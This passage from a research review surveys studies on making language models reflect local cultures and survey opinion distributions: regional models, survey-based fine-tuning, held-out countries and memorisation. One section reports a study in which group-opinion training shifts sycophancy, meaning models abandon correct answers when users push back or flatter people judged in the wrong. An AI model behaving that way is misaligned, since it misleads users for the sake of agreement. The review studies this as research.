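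Command R+ also generated much of the new material. To write the stories, it had to know the dialects and a fair amount about local life, so the training supplied the small model with knowledge selected from what the larger one already had. The method therefore depends on finding a model that already knows the community's language. El Mekki and colleagues warn that it may not work for extremely under-resourced languages such as Berber, which millions of Moroccans speak. They add that the generated text seldom captures nuance, humour or implicit knowledge.

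The researchers also tested the model on questions from the World Values Survey. Its answers moved closer to those of Moroccans and Egyptians on most topics, although not on religion in Morocco. But Command R+ worked from descriptions of local people taken from the same survey, so the tested model may have been repeating opinions from its training data.

### Fluent models with foreign values

A model trained for a region doesn't necessarily take on the region's values. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six models built for India with six general ones by placing each on the World Values Survey's cultural map. When the prompt named no country, every Indian model was further from India on the map than the United States is.

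The researchers also used 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans differ. None of the models they could test leaned significantly towards India under the default prompt. Asked in a survey whether military rule would be a good way to govern, 30% of Indians chose "very good" and 17% chose "very bad". Sarvam-M, the strongest of the Indian models, put 98% of its probability on "very bad".

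That answer may reflect post-training more than what the model has learned about India. Developers train assistants to be cautious about politics, and a model can have learned that many Indians would welcome military rule without recommending it. But Sarvam-M and the others did no better when the researchers told them to answer as an average Indian. On the cultural map, this instruction moved the general models about 20% closer to India and the Indian models only 6% closer. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that regional training made the Indian models more rigid, which would resemble the loss of steerability that Dierking and colleagues produced on purpose.

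Nor did regional training reliably add knowledge. For four of the Indian models, the researchers could test the general model that the developers had started from:

| General model → Indian model | Correct on questions about India |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B → Gajendra | 57% → 45% |
| Llama 2 7B → Airavata | 57% → 52% |
| Gemma 7B → Aryabhatta | 50% → 53% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B → Sarvam-M | 81% → 79% |

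There were only 46 questions, so all but the first of these changes amount to one or two questions each. Still, there is no sign of the large gains seen in Danish and Japanese. Agarwal and colleagues blame a shortage of text grounded in Indian culture, especially for pretraining. The Danish results are consistent with this explanation, because there too a model could learn the language without learning much about its speakers.

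In *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness*, Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for measurable properties that would let developers predict which training sets will help. They took 9 to 13 datasets in each of Arabic, Japanese and Chinese and measured how varied the wording was, how rich the vocabulary was and how similar the examples were in meaning. They then trained three models on each dataset and tested them on cultural knowledge, values and norms.

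No property predicted success across languages and models. The researchers found some strong correlations, but they calculated more than a hundred for Arabic alone, from only nine datasets, so a few would have looked strong by chance. In a follow-up experiment, they trained models on the examples that scored highest or lowest on a combination of properties, and compared them with models trained on a random sample. For the most promising Arabic combination, the highest-scoring examples beat the random sample nine times out of 15, and the lowest-scoring ones beat it eight times out of 15. If the combination measured quality, the lowest-scoring examples should usually have done worse than the random sample.

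One selection of examples from an Arabic instruction set improved a DeepSeek model but worsened a Llama model by about the same amount. Masoud and colleagues conclude that the quality of cultural training data depends partly on the model. This could be because the models had learned different things beforehand, but they also differ in size and in how their developers trained them.

### How little reaches the rarest cultures

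Igbo is one of the few sparsely represented cultures for which researchers have tested a model with extra local pretraining. Uzor and colleagues included AfriqueQwen 14B in their tests. It belongs to a family of models, described in *AfriqueLLM* (2026), that were adapted to African languages through continued pretraining.

AfriqueQwen answered 99.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly in English and 74.4% in Igbo. Llama 3.3 70B, a general model five times the size, scored 99.0% in English but only 46.1% in Igbo. Training on African text may have helped AfriqueQwen use in Igbo what both models could already recognise in English. But Uzor and colleagues did not test the Qwen model that AfriqueQwen is based on, so the difference could have other causes. The English scores are also weak evidence of understanding, because other models did badly when they had to explain their answers.

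Elsewhere in Africa, the evidence is thinner. *Afri-MCQA* (2026) covers 15 African languages with questions that native speakers wrote about images. Models with downloadable weights got almost none of the open-ended questions right in those languages. *Afri-MCQA* calls for culturally grounded pretraining, but a benchmark can't show whether that would work. After Sahu and colleagues trained their small model on cultural material, it scored 0.67 on everyday questions about the United States and 0.20 on those about Nigeria.

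Some training does cover rarer languages, but mainly to teach translation. *The African Languages Lab* (2025) reports large average gains in translation across 31 languages, including Fula and Kikongo, which the original model could barely translate. It leaves out nine more languages because they had too little training data or because the standard test doesn't include them. Being able to translate a judgment, such as an elder's ruling on a harvest, doesn't mean a model has learned to make one.

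Few researchers have tried more because some languages have so little text available. The Lab's collection has about 2.9 billion tokens of Amharic but only 55 million of Tshiluba, a language of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. NileChat's training mixture was more than a thousand times larger than the Tshiluba collection. Its method also requires a model that can already write the language well.

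A preference set like CARE is far easier to make. Nine native speakers did most of the work for three cultures, and a similar group could do the same for Igbo or Tshiluba. But CARE's results suggest that such a set helps most when a model has already learned something about the culture, and none of these studies tested one on a people about whom models may have learned almost nothing. Nor did any of them train a model on an Indigenous community's own accounts of how to live and then test it on new cases.

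## What training on survey answers adds

Local text and native speakers' ratings are scarce for most cultures, but people in dozens of countries have already answered the same survey questions. Developers can turn those answers into training data without hiring anyone. Choenni and Shutova put a few of these answers in each prompt, while other researchers have trained models on thousands of them.

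*CultureLLM* (2024), an early version of this approach, started with a sample of World Values Survey questions and each culture's answers to them. It generated paraphrases of each question, kept the answer the same, and trained a separate model for each culture, such as Arabic and Turkish. Each question came with a single answer, so the models could not learn how divided a population was.

Newer methods use the whole distribution. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, asked models questions such as how someone from Andorra would describe their interest in politics. In the survey, 15% of Andorrans said they were very interested, 29% somewhat, 28% not very and 28% not at all. The model gives each answer's letter some probability of being the next token. Training adjusts a small set of added weights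 to reduce

loss = Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of people who chose answer i and qᵢ is the model's probability for it.

Suppose a model starts out overconfident, with 85% on "somewhat" and 5%, 8% and 2% on the other three answers. Its loss is 0.94, and its Wasserstein distance from the Andorrans' answers is 0.27. If it gave each answer 25%, the loss would fall to 0.03 and the distance to 0.06. A model can therefore improve a lot by becoming less confident, without learning anything about Andorra.

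A model trained on survey answers can also memorise them, since the full profile for 200 questions fits in less than two kilobytes. The important test is how well the model predicts the answers from a country that the researchers left out of training.

### Countries left out of training

Cao and colleagues trained seven models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on 46 countries' answers to 150 questions about matters such as trust, corruption and migration. They left out eight African countries, 11 countries with medium GDP, and all questions about politics. Nigeria and Morocco are in both groups of countries. The table gives the distance between people's answers and the predictions of one model, the assistant version of Llama 3 8B. The middle column gives the distance when the researchers replaced the country's name in the prompt with another chosen at random.

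| Countries and questions | Untrained | Trained, wrong country named | Trained, right country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training countries, new questions | 0.130 | 0.077 | 0.073 |
| African countries, training questions | 0.139 | 0.077 | 0.060 |
| African countries, new questions | 0.126 | 0.082 | 0.080 |
| Medium-GDP countries, training questions | 0.145 | 0.073 | 0.053 |
| Medium-GDP countries, new questions | 0.141 | 0.071 | 0.067 |

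Training more than halved the distance for African countries on familiar questions, although the model had not trained on a single African answer. There are three plausible explanations:

- *Unlocked knowledge*: in pretraining, the model learned what Nigerians think, and practice on other countries helped it express this as percentages.
- *Borrowing*: the model applies what it learned about one country to similar ones, such as Jordan's answers to Egypt.
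- *Calibration*: the model learned what survey results look like in general. People seldom agree unanimously, and some answers are popular nearly everywhere.

Only unlocked knowledge would mean that the model already represented the left-out country's own values. Borrowing requires only that the model represent which countries resemble each other, and calibration requires no information about the country.

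### Swapping the country's name

The wrong-country test suggests that the improvement comes mainly from calibration. When the prompt named the wrong country, the trained model kept 78% of its improvement for African countries on familiar questions and 96% on new ones. The average across all seven models and all the tests was about 81%.

Cao and colleagues conclude, more favourably, that training made the models more sensitive to the country. They report that the trained models' scores fell by 16.7% when the country name was wrong. They used a different measure, a similarity score from 0 to 1, but the paper's table of results shows a drop of only about 3% on that measure. Sensitivity did increase, though from almost nothing, as a wrong name lowered the average score by 0.005 before training and by 0.026 afterwards.

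On familiar questions about African countries, shuffling the answer options lowered Llama's similarity score about as much as naming the wrong country in the prompt. The score fell from 0.881 to 0.820 with shuffled options and to 0.826 with the wrong country. The researchers regard the effect of option order as minor, and by that standard the effect of the country is minor too.

The results for new questions fit the same explanation. The model had trained on 150 answers from each of the 46 training countries and none from the African ones, yet it predicted both groups' political answers about equally well (0.073 and 0.080). If those answers had taught it each country's outlook, it should have had a clearer advantage on the training countries. Llama's similarity score on a different survey, the Pew Global Attitudes Survey, also rose by nearly the same amount for ten of the training countries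 (0.150) and the 11 medium-GDP countries it had not trained on (0.142).

Some of the improvement depended on the country. With the right African country in the prompt, the distance on familiar questions was 0.060 instead of 0.077. The model must have learned the information behind this difference in pretraining, because even to predict Egypt's answers from Jordan's, it would need to know that the two countries are alike. This is modest evidence that the model has latent knowledge about countries missing from the survey training data.

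It is harder to tell whether training unlocked knowledge the model already had or let it borrow from similar countries. The training set included several Middle Eastern countries, so borrowing should have helped most with Egypt, Libya, Morocco and Tunisia. But Llama's guesses at the most common answer to familiar questions were most accurate for Ethiopia and Nigeria, at close to 80%. That counts against simple borrowing from neighbours, unless answers in those two countries are closer to the world average. Researchers could test this by replacing "Nigeria" with "Ghana" instead of with a random country. If the predictions stayed just as accurate, the model would probably be using general knowledge of West Africa.

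A good baseline without a language model would also help. Cao and colleagues predicted African countries' answers to each familiar question by averaging the 46 training countries' answers, which gave a similarity score of only 0.509. The trained model scored 0.826 with the wrong country named. These scores are hard to reconcile, since a model that ignores the country can rely on little except such averages. It is therefore unclear how much better the trained model is than a simple calculation.

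Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, gave models a small sample of responses to a question and asked them to predict how everyone had answered. They then checked whether the predictions were closer to the full results than the sample itself was. Llama 3 8B, trained on the sample in the same way as in Cao and colleagues' study, did no better than the sample. Averaged over five surveys, its predictions were 0.139 away from the full results, while the sample was 0.135 away. (These distances use a different scale from those above.)

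Huang and colleagues think language models are better at predicting how groups' answers differ than at predicting the answers themselves. A model may fail to predict how many people like sports cars, but it can predict that young adults like them more than middle-aged people do. The researchers therefore added a training stage. They estimated how answers shift when one characteristic changes, such as living in a city instead of the countryside, by comparing all the pairs of groups that differ only in that characteristic. Then they trained the model to apply the same shift to groups with few respondents. The added training reduced Llama's distance to 0.113.

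For the African countries in Cao and colleagues' paper, the method reduced the distance for a related Llama model from 0.073 to 0.064 on familiar questions and from 0.087 to 0.079 on new ones. These results fit Wedgwood and colleagues' finding that prompted models usually got the direction of a country's best-known differences right but missed the details. But they don't show that the knowledge of differences came from pretraining. Pooling many pairs of groups, as an ordinary regression also does, would make estimates for small groups more reliable even if the model knew nothing about them.

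### Groups within one country

If training on surveys mainly improves calibration, it should help with almost any population, and it should help poorly calibrated models most. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, found both patterns in the United States. Their dataset, SubPOP, pairs 3,362 questions with the answers of 22 groups, such as Southerners or people without a high-school diploma. They trained four models on questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, then tested the models on other topics from the same panel and on the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs.

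The researchers report that training reduced the error by 32% to 46% on the new topics and by 39% to 42% on the other survey, compared with the best alternative methods. (Their table of averages gives 32% to 40% for the new topics.) Here are the distances for the smallest model and the largest:

| | Equal probability for every answer | Best prompt, no training | After training | Second sample of the same people |
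|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, new topics | 0.178 | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.031 |
| Llama 3 70B, new topics | 0.178 | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Llama 2 7B, other survey | 0.208 | 0.206 | 0.121 | 0.033 |
| Llama 3 70B, other survey | 0.208 | 0.160 | 0.096 | 0.033 |

The last column shows how much results vary by chance when researchers resample the original respondents, so no method could be expected to do better.

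Before training, Llama 2 predicted Americans' opinions barely better than if it had given every answer equal probability. It can't have known so little about the United States, so most of its problem must have been turning what it knew into percentages. After training, it nearly matched a newer model ten times its size on the new topics, though it remained further behind on the other survey. Training on a quarter of the data gave the models 72% to 78% of the total improvement, as one would expect if much of the task was learning a general skill.

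The improvement was also similar for groups that were not in the training data. SubPOP has no results by age, but training on it closed 45% of the gap between Llama 2's predictions and the best achievable predictions for age groups, compared with 47% for the groups it was trained on. Better calibration alone could produce this similarity.

Another test shows that calibration isn't the whole explanation. Suh and colleagues asked the trained model to answer as a person with one level of education and compared its predictions with the answers of people at every level. The match worsened as the gap between the two levels grew, just as it does when people's own answers are compared. The untrained model showed no such pattern, so training had made the model respond to the group's label. The training data covered only two of the six levels: people without a high-school diploma and college graduates.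 Most of the other levels lie between these two, so the model could have interpolated their opinions.

Calibration also can't explain a result in Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*. They turned Pew questions into ordinary chat requests and trained four models to prefer replies that argued for the most common answer in one of 13 American groups. The test prompts never named the group. On new questions where groups disagreed, the trained models chose their own group's most common answer 41% of the time and another group's 28% of the time. Both figures were 29% before training, and general calibration would have raised both.

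Naming the group in a prompt produced a much smaller difference, 30% against 28%. The group's answers to other questions evidently gave the models a better cue than its name did. The same result for a sparsely represented culture would be good evidence that its people's answers had selected an outlook already in the model. But Zhao and colleagues took their test and training questions from the same rounds of the survey, so they often covered similar topics. A simple statistical model might also predict a group's views on one gun law from its views on another.

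### When training on one group changes answers for others

Czolgowski and Iyasele tried to correct a model only for the groups it misrepresented most. They again used the question about the importance of God, with groups from the United States, Slovakia and China. The five worst results for Bielik, the Polish model, were all for American groups. The researchers trained it on those groups' most common answers to 236 questions unrelated to religion, then asked it about God again.

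All five groups improved, by an average of 17%. Czolgowski and Iyasele infer that the model had learned transferable patterns in how Americans answer. The results for everyone else suggest otherwise:

| Groups not in the training data | Average change in distance | Improved | Worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other American groups | +6% | 6 | 6 |
| Slovak groups | −10% | 20 | 3 |
| Chinese groups | +50% | 3 | 20 |

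Training made Bielik give higher numbers whichever group it was answering for. This moved its answers closer to those of religious Americans and moderately religious Slovaks, but much further from those of secular Chinese respondents. For elderly Chinese men with little education, the distance between the model's answers and the real ones more than tripled. If the model had learned something specific to Americans, its answers for the other American groups should have improved most.

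The researchers also trained Qwen3 4B on five Chinese groups, and its predictions for four of them got worse. In the example they plot, an elderly Chinese man with a mid-level education, the model's answers became *more* religious. Its predictions for Americans improved by 13.5%, although it was trained only on Chinese answers. Whether predictions improved or got worse therefore had little to do with whose answers the model was trained on.

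Czolgowski and Iyasele describe the effect as moving bias from one culture to another. It did not show up in the overall average for the groups outside the training set because the gains and losses partly cancelled out. Anyone who trained a model on Nigerian answers and tested it only on Nigeria could miss the same problem.

Training a model to match a group's opinions can also change unrelated behaviour. Zhao and colleagues measured *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. One test checked whether a model gives up a correct answer when the user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Another measured how warmly it supports people on a Reddit forum whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong. None of the test prompts contained any sign of the user's background.

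Training shifted these measures in different directions for different groups, so much of the change doesn't show in the average. A model could hedge less and still give in more often on matters of fact. The intended benefits were also uneven. Models already matched Democrats better than Republicans, and the same amount of training for each group roughly doubled the gap. The match with women started lower than the match with men, but improved about three times as much and ended higher. Developers who gave every culture an equal amount of data could therefore still serve some cultures much better than others.

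### What a matching survey profile can leave out

A model that matches one survey should also do well on other surveys if it has picked up a population's values. *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning* (Masoud, Ferianc et al., 2025) tested this with a method that adds very little information. It left four models' weights unchanged and searched for a soft prompt of ten vectors that would make a model's answers produce a country's scores on Hofstede's six dimensions. The search's only feedback was how far the six scores were from the target, measured at most a few hundred times, so anything else the vectors brought out was probably already in the model.

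The vectors improved the match to Hofstede's scores in 15 of 16 combinations of model and country. For Saudi Arabia, the average error of one Llama model fell from 37 points to 8. The researchers could not hold out any of Hofstede's questions, because the scores depend on all of them, so they used the World Values Survey as a separate test. Prompts with a few written examples of the culture came closer to the survey than the vectors did in 9 of the 16 combinations, including all four for Saudi Arabia. The vectors were better at ordering the survey's value dimensions in 12 of 16, but with only four dimensions to order, this could easily arise by chance.

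The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, also improved on questions about Chinese culture, from 18% correct to 47%. Masoud and colleagues suggest that the vectors brought out knowledge the model already had. But both scores are below their 50% baseline, so the vectors may mostly have helped the model answer in the required form.

A model can match the distribution of a population's answers to every question and still miss which opinions the same people tend to hold. Suppose half of a community says religion is very important and half says divorce is never acceptable. If these are the same people, 50% of the community holds both views, but if the two views are unrelated, only 25% does. The survey results for each question are identical in both cases, but a devout woman who asks about leaving her husband would need different advice about how her family is likely to react.

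Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested a version of this with ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives. For every pair among 175 questions, they calculated whether groups that scored higher on one also scored higher on the other. They then compared the pattern in people's answers with the pattern in a model's. They had a small model, Phi-3, answer for each group either by naming the group in the prompt or by using OpinionGPT, a set of Phi-3 versions trained on what members of each group had written on Reddit.

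| | Match with people's pattern, by question | Match with people's pattern, by topic |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on each group's Reddit posts | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Prompt naming the group | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| One half of the survey sample against the other | 0.999 | 0.997 |

A score of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. OpinionGPT matched the answers to individual questions better than the prompt did for eight of the ten groups, but it lost almost all of the pattern connecting those answers. The researchers suggest this happened because each group had separately trained weights, which could diverge, whereas a prompt uses the same model for every group.

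OpinionGPT was not trained on surveys, so its failure doesn't show that survey-trained models would fail too. But the usual training loss scores each question separately, so it doesn't reward a model for connecting its answers. Williams and colleagues also compared group averages rather than individuals, so the experiment did not test whether devout people oppose divorce. Testing that would require a model to answer a whole questionnaire as one person.

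The Reddit-trained model often exaggerated disagreement within a group. Training on individual survey answers has had the opposite effect. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) trained six models on the answers of 20 people from each of 14 countries, then had the models answer as other people from the same survey. Each prompt gave the person's country, region, sex, age, education and social class. The models' answers came closer to people's by between 1.7 and 11.9 points out of 100, but they also became much more alike:

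| | People | Models before training | Models after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between people from different countries (0 to 100) | 37.9 | 17.5 to 31.2 | 3.9 to 10.0 |
| Different answers used per question | 3.6 | 2.1 to 2.7 | 1.1 to 1.7 |
| Choice of the most common human answer | 50% | 39% to 42% | 48% to 58% |

In the survey, 54% of respondents said they trust people of another nationality "somewhat". Nearly all the trained models gave the answer "not very much" every time, whoever they were answering for. The models often used only one answer per question, so they lost the differences within countries as well as between them.

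The comparison with people exaggerates the loss, though, because the researchers had the models give only their most likely answer. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 55% in another trust foreigners. A model that represented both figures accurately would answer "trust" for everyone in both countries, even though two people chosen at random, one from each country, would disagree 49% of the time. So even an accurate model would show some uniformity under these rules. The fall in variety during training is more informative, because the rules were the same before and after, but some of the earlier variety may have been stereotype or noise.

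Training a model on the share of people who chose each answer, as Cao and colleagues did, should preserve more disagreement within each country, but it doesn't guarantee differences between countries. Cao and colleagues found that, with or without this training, their models' predictions varied less from country to country than people's answers did.

Training on survey answers may make models match minorities within a country less well, but the evidence is mixed. Zhang and colleagues report that training harmed the Nigerian group that the models matched worst, across all model families. But in their table, three of the six models got worse for that group and three got better. All six got worse when the researchers left American and Australian answers out of the training data, which suggests that Western answers had not been crowding out Nigerian ones.

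Text that describes a culture may supply some of what survey answers lack. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that training on WVS answers alone can make cultures more alike and interfere with a model's factual knowledge. They added Wikipedia text and short social situations from NormAd, the benchmark of acceptable behaviour. These texts state facts and norms that survey percentages do not contain. Models then distinguished more clearly between cultures, although the effect on other tasks varied.

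### Whether the models had seen the results before

If researchers leave a country out of their training set, its survey results may still be in the model's pretraining data. The World Values Survey publishes its results question by question, and academics and journalists write about them. A model could therefore predict Nigerian answers using latent knowledge of the published Nigerian results rather than of how Nigerians live.

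The wrong-country test suggests that exact recall contributed little to Cao and colleagues' results. A model that had memorized the Nigerian figures should have done much worse when the prompt named another country. But larger models have probably memorized more of the published results. Researchers could test them on the survey's eighth wave before its results appear online, or on new questions they ask people themselves and keep private. If the predictions were just as accurate on unpublished answers, they could not have come from memory.

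### Peoples without a survey

The method needs enough survey answers from a community. Poland was not in the WVS's seventh wave, so Czolgowski and Iyasele compared a Polish model with Slovak respondents. They also dropped nine of their 72 demographic groups because each had fewer than ten respondents. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, where people speak Tshiluba, is not among Cao and colleagues' 65 countries.

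If 200 people in a Nigerian sample of 1,200 were Igbo, researchers could estimate Igbo answers separately from the national average, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points on an evenly divided question. Training on those estimates might teach a model how religious Igbo people are or how much they trust the police. The questionnaire has no question about how to divide a harvest between branches of a family, so the model would have to infer that rule from its other training.

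Training on survey answers from other countries can make a model less overconfident about a people no one has surveyed. But it cannot teach the model what is distinctive about them, and without any answers from that people, nobody can check whether the model's predictions are right. A few hundred interviews would be enough for a first check, and developers would learn more by using those answers for testing than by training on them.
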